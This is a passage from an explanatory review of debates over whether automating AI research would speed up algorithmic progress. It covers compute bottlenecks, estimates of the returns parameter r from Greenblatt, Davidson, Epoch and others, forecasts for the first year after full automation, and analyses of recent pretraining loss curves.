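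Greenblatt replied that this was the wrong test. Researchers can discover an advance at small scale even if it works much better at large scale, as long as they can predict from small experiments how the benefit will grow. In the discussion under Josephson's cross-post of the piece, he pointed out that the piece's three largest advances all came from tiny experiments. These were the transformer, mixture-of-experts (which activates only part of a network at a time) and multi-query attention (which saves memory when a model generates text). Their inventors used about 10^19 FLOP, which is around an hour on one H100 and about seven orders of magnitude less than the largest training runs of May 2025.

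He also noted that the team had tested only one supposedly compute-dependent advance, multi-query attention, and had measured whether it improved the model's accuracy in training. Multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, which the team didn't measure and which engineers can largely predict by calculating memory use. The experiments therefore give almost no support to the claim about large compute.

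Greenblatt acknowledged that the historical examples have limits too. Very large single advances are probably the easiest to notice early, so they may be unrepresentative, and the versions in modern models probably benefited from bigger experiments. He thought it quite plausible that the unpublished methods of today's companies are much harder to predict from small tests. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale, according to a later newsletter essay from Epoch AI. Extra researchers can't remove those false leads without better theory or more large experiments.

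Davidson also argued that if most advances bring bigger benefits at larger scales, the steady pace of algorithmic progress may have depended on training runs getting steadily bigger. Holding compute constant would then bring much steeper diminishing returns, even if small experiments predicted everything perfectly. Greenblatt agreed this was a good point.

### Gains that grow with scale

Six months later, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much past gains depend on scale. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the kind of language network that transformers replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

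Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. Two changes that matter more at larger scale account for 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically: the switch to transformers (352 times) and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data (3.7 times). At small scales, all the advances they considered gave a combined gain of less than 100 times.

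These results support Davidson's worry about diminishing returns more than Josephson's claim about discovery. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may struggle to spot such advances before using a lot of compute. Yet the transformer was already eight times better at the easy target, so researchers with few chips could have spotted it. The data rule fits their warning better. The old and new rules perform almost equally well at small scales, and later researchers traced the old rule's errors partly to the small models used to derive it.

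Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much more slowly efficiency would have improved at a fixed scale, using figures from an earlier version of the study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew. For runs of a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the transformer. If neither AutomatedCorp nor NormalCorp could enlarge its training runs, a "year of progress" would therefore be worth roughly half as much as the historical record suggests. This wouldn't directly reduce AutomatedCorp's advantage, since both companies have the same compute.

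The LSTM experiments, though, stopped more than six orders of magnitude short of the largest runs to which the study applied their results, as the newsletter essay from Epoch AI notes. Its author also argues that much of the recent progress came from better training data, which may depend less on scale. He or she still leans towards strong compute bottlenecks, partly because if large improvements at fixed compute were easy to find, people would already have found them. But Greenblatt's slow aliens could have made the same argument about everything that human researchers have found since.

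### What losing compute would cost

Greenblatt accepts that compute matters. In the discussion with Josephson, he estimated that cutting a company's compute to a fifth while keeping the same human researchers would slow its algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2. If AI did all the research, the same cut would slow progress by a factor of about 3.5, because the company would have fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

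He gets these figures from the ρ = 0 formula. With an exponent of 0.5 on compute, a fivefold cut slows human researchers by 5^0.5, or 2.2 times, and a slightly lower exponent from the survey used for *AI 2027* gives 2. After the same cut, a fully automated company would also run a fifth as many AI researchers. With a parallelisation penalty of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.5 on labour, that slows research by another factor of 5^0.25, for a total slowdown of about 3.3 times. He rounds this up to 3.5, partly because he expects compute for experiments to have a higher exponent once research is fully automated.

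That last adjustment is a partial concession to the sceptics, because the exponent on compute rises with abundant labour only if ρ is below 0. At ρ = 0, it stays the same however much labour there is. But a ρ slightly below 0 wouldn't cancel the gain. With ρ at −0.1, AutomatedCorp in the worked example would still be about 9 times faster than NormalCorp, instead of 13.

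## Whether the speed-up would feed on itself, and how much progress it would bring

With compute fixed, the speed-up from automation would compound only if better AI added research labour faster than new ideas became harder to find.

### The test for acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the number of researchers grows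 faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. "Software" covers everything except hardware. An improvement that makes AI smarter counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

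Progress can still be fast for a while if r is below 1. Forethought works through a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

### Greenblatt's calculation and its correction

Greenblatt made his own estimate in forum comments in early 2025. He used yearly growth rates for language models of 3.5 times for algorithms, 4 times for compute and 1.6 times for labour after the parallelisation penalty. To weight compute against labour, he guessed, partly from polls, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. That implies an exponent of 0.4 for compute (10^0.4 is about 2.5) and 0.6 for labour.

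He first looked for a constant, c, that would turn a year's growth in inputs into a year's progress:

3.5 = c × 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, so c ≈ 1.52

Doubling the labour then gave 1.52 × 2^0.6, or about 2.3. This was more than 2, so he concluded that the loop would probably accelerate.

A commenter called Deep noticed that c depends on the length of the period. If the same trends are measured over six months instead of a year, the method gives about 1.9, which is below 2 and reverses the conclusion. Deep compared growth rates instead, since they don't depend on the period:

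r = 0.6 × ln 3.5 / (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

The denominator is the combined growth rate of labour and compute. Without the 0.6 in front, the result is about 1.5, so algorithmic efficiency doubles about one and a half times whenever the combined input doubles. The 0.6 is there because only labour grows once compute is fixed. Greenblatt agreed that he had made a mistake. With the corrected formula, his range for algorithmic progress, 3 to 4 times a year, gives an r between 0.79 and 0.99, which is below the threshold, though only just at the top.

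### How much credit to give for smarter AI

The corrected formula treats a twofold improvement in algorithms as a twofold increase in research labour. Greenblatt had estimated roughly the same rate from the cost and speed of running models. He guessed that halving the compute needed for training is about as hard as making a model 2.4 times cheaper to run, and that the smaller model would also run somewhat faster. After the parallelisation penalty, these gains amount to about one doubling of labour. But he was unsure of the exponent used to get the 2.4, and the values he found plausible would put r anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.4.

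Davidson replied that this left out most of the benefit of smarter AI. A company can use better algorithms to train a more capable model, and he estimated that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings of labour. Greenblatt accepted this. This adjustment replaces ln(3.5) in the formula with ln(3.5²), which doubles r to 1.8.

The conclusion therefore depends on a conversion factor that nobody has measured in AI research. Any factor above about 1.1 puts r over the threshold. Davidson's factor of 2 is a compromise between toy machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Neither measures how much more research a smarter AI would get done.

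Another commenter argued that research judgement could improve a lot, since the best researchers may be ten times better at it than those at the 90th percentile, despite having almost the same brains and experience. Greenblatt thought this might justify a factor of about 1.3, which would make r about 1.2.

### Davidson's estimate

Davidson started from image recognition, where the data are better, and adjusted the result in steps:

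| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training efficiency also makes AI smarter | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new ideas on | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use these steps and give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. This estimate follows from the range, because the distribution they chose puts 58% of the probability above 1.

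Only the starting value of r is a statistical estimate, and it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The adjustments, which rest largely on judgement, raise it almost threefold and then lower it more than threefold, so a modest error in any of them could move the final value across the threshold.

Greenblatt doubted the last step. Davidson assumes r falls by the same amount with every tenfold improvement in software, but Greenblatt expected it to fall more sharply near the limit, partly because of how progress in semiconductors had slowed. He still lowered his probability of a software-only singularity a little for this, but raised it more for smarter AI, which took it from about 50% to "maybe" 60%.

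Even an r of 1.2 would bring only mild acceleration. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p allows for crowding and fixed compute. Their central assumptions make p about 0.3, so each doubling would take about 3% less time than the last. Since r falls steadily to zero at the limits of software, the acceleration would end when r reaches 1, about a sixth of the way to those limits, counted in doublings.

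### What the probabilities refer to

Greenblatt's 60% is for a different event from Davidson and Houlden's figure, so the similarity between the two does not show agreement. Davidson's own April 2025 forecast, in his Forethought note on compute, is for a third event.

| Forecast by | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | r is above 1 when AI first fully automates AI research | About 60% |
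| Greenblatt | A software-only singularity takes effective compute more than 500 times above trend | About 60% |
| Davidson | Effective compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware | 10–40% |

A 500-fold gain is about five years of algorithmic progress at 3.5 times a year. Greenblatt's forecast has no deadline for reaching it, while Davidson's requires a much larger gain within a year. If r began just above 1 and soon fell, the 500-fold gain would happen but the larger, faster one would not. Someone could accept all three forecasts without contradiction.

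### Estimates from company data

Epoch AI later made a similar calculation with data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Each year, compute had grown by a factor of about 3.7, staff by 2.3 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Epoch gave compute a weight of two-thirds, based on its share of research spending. With both inputs growing, returns came to about 0.96. With only labour growing, they fell to a third of that, about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1. Epoch's estimates from counts of published papers had started above 1 but fell below it after the same correction.

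This differs from Greenblatt's view mainly in two numbers, compute's weight and how many times each algorithmic gain is counted. If compute's weight is 0.4, as he guessed, Epoch's company data give an r of about 0.64. Counting each gain twice instead, as Davidson does, also gives about 0.64. Making both changes gives about 1.3.

Epoch's weight is based on actual spending, but it is right only if companies can buy as much labour as they want at the going wage. As Greenblatt argued about the slow and fast companies, they can't buy researchers who are much faster at any wage. The data also leave out research done elsewhere, such as at universities. That research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r.

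### How much progress the first year would bring

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt's median estimate is that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation, if the company goes as fast as it can. That is about five years of overall AI progress at the earlier rate, which he puts at a 15-fold increase per year.

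He suggests a company could turn each order of magnitude into three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a large gain in ability. He assumes it starts with the equivalent of 20,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. A year later it would have 20 million AI researchers working at 200 times human speed. They could do as much work in parallel as 4 billion people, each far better than any human researcher.

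Greenblatt estimated the gain in ability by comparing successive AI models with the spread of human scores. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. He therefore expects a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude of effective compute. Six orders of magnitude would take the AIs from slightly below the best human researchers to about six standard deviations above them.

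This is a long extrapolation from tests designed for people. Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than his usual work and says that extra ability might stop making much difference soon after AI passes the human range. His estimate of the number of copies depends on getting the six orders of magnitude, but not on the tests.

Davidson and Houlden reach a somewhat more cautious forecast by simulation. They assume that full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress then starts 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. With compute held constant, they find about a 60% chance of at least three years of overall AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten.

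The feedback loop has little effect on these forecasts for the first year, which would be much the same if progress neither accelerated nor slowed after the initial speed-up. The forecasts are based on the assumption that half of past progress came from software, so three years of overall progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The distribution for the initial speed-up gives about a 60% chance that it is already that large. Ten years of progress in one requires a factor of 20, and the chance that the initial speed-up is that large is about 17%. In the first year, the size of the initial speed-up, which is the subject of the dispute over compute, matters more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

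### Patel's objections

By August 2026, Greenblatt's median was "something like four or five years of AI progress in a single year". When he gave this estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked what such a speed-up would have meant in the past. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Greenblatt thought Mythos, Anthropic's leading model at the time of the podcast, had taken a little over a thousand times more. To match Mythos, automated researchers in GPT-3's day would have had to find every later improvement in algorithms, plus enough others to make up for having less compute.

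Greenblatt agreed that this was the claim. He estimated that training a model with today's methods and GPT-3's compute would make it somewhat better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best model of three years earlier. Five years of overall progress on fixed compute would therefore require perhaps eight years of algorithmic progress. His comparison suggests the requirement might be closer to ten years, because more than six years of better algorithms had matched only a little over three years of overall progress.

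Patel also thought that much of the recent progress came from human experts, whose judgement companies buy as worked examples and training tasks, and that automated researchers couldn't just think this data up. Greenblatt replied that removing the last two doublings of expert data wouldn't make a huge difference to AI research. He said training tasks had improved mostly because companies had learned which ones to build and used AI to build them. He also guessed that companies spent 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data.

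Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would halt without it. He is right that an input can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending. But Greenblatt was arguing that progress doesn't need ever more expert data, which could be true even if removing all expert data would be disastrous.

Patel and a student, Jerry Han, had already started an experiment on a related question. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), they trained small models using different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient.

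The improvements came from collecting and filtering web text, which Greenblatt counts as algorithmic progress because automated researchers could test different filters themselves, so this doesn't show that progress depended on human experts. Patel and Han accept that such work might go much faster after automation. The size of the two gains is more awkward for Greenblatt, because together they come to only about 1.9 times a year, well below the 3.5 he used to calculate r. But the experiment covered only small models and the first stage of training, so it probably missed much of the progress.

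Greenblatt and Patel left one objection unresolved, about which skills companies can train AI to have. AI can practise making a small model learn faster, because the result is easy to measure. Patel doubted that this practice would teach AI to come up with something like scaling laws, the rules that predict how performance improves with compute and data. He doubted even more that it would teach AI to run a business or persuade a politician.

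Greenblatt thought that AI research involves fewer deep ideas than mathematics and more practical intuition, which AI could learn from many small experiments. He expected AI to have the most trouble with decisions about very large experiments, where a company gets only a few tries. Companies could make their largest runs smaller to get more practice, though this would lower performance somewhat. AIs trained on a wide enough range of tasks might learn to pick up new fields quickly, including business and politics. Even AIs that were good only at research could transform the world by designing chips, factories and robots. Patel thought Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speed-up was plausible.

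### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 models in that record for METR. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

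The curve shows loss by release date, so it can't separate the effects of more compute, better algorithms and added AI labour. It therefore doesn't show that research became seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thought that more efficient use of compute was a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If so, better algorithms explain much of the acceleration, but people may still have found most of the improvements.

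The forum user gw (2026) offered an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that doesn't require any speed-up from AI. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, it could have applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used chips it already had for much larger runs. This would bend the curve sharply at about the right time, though gw didn't claim to know that it had happened.

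Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. So a speed-up in that stage wouldn't appear in either company's curve.
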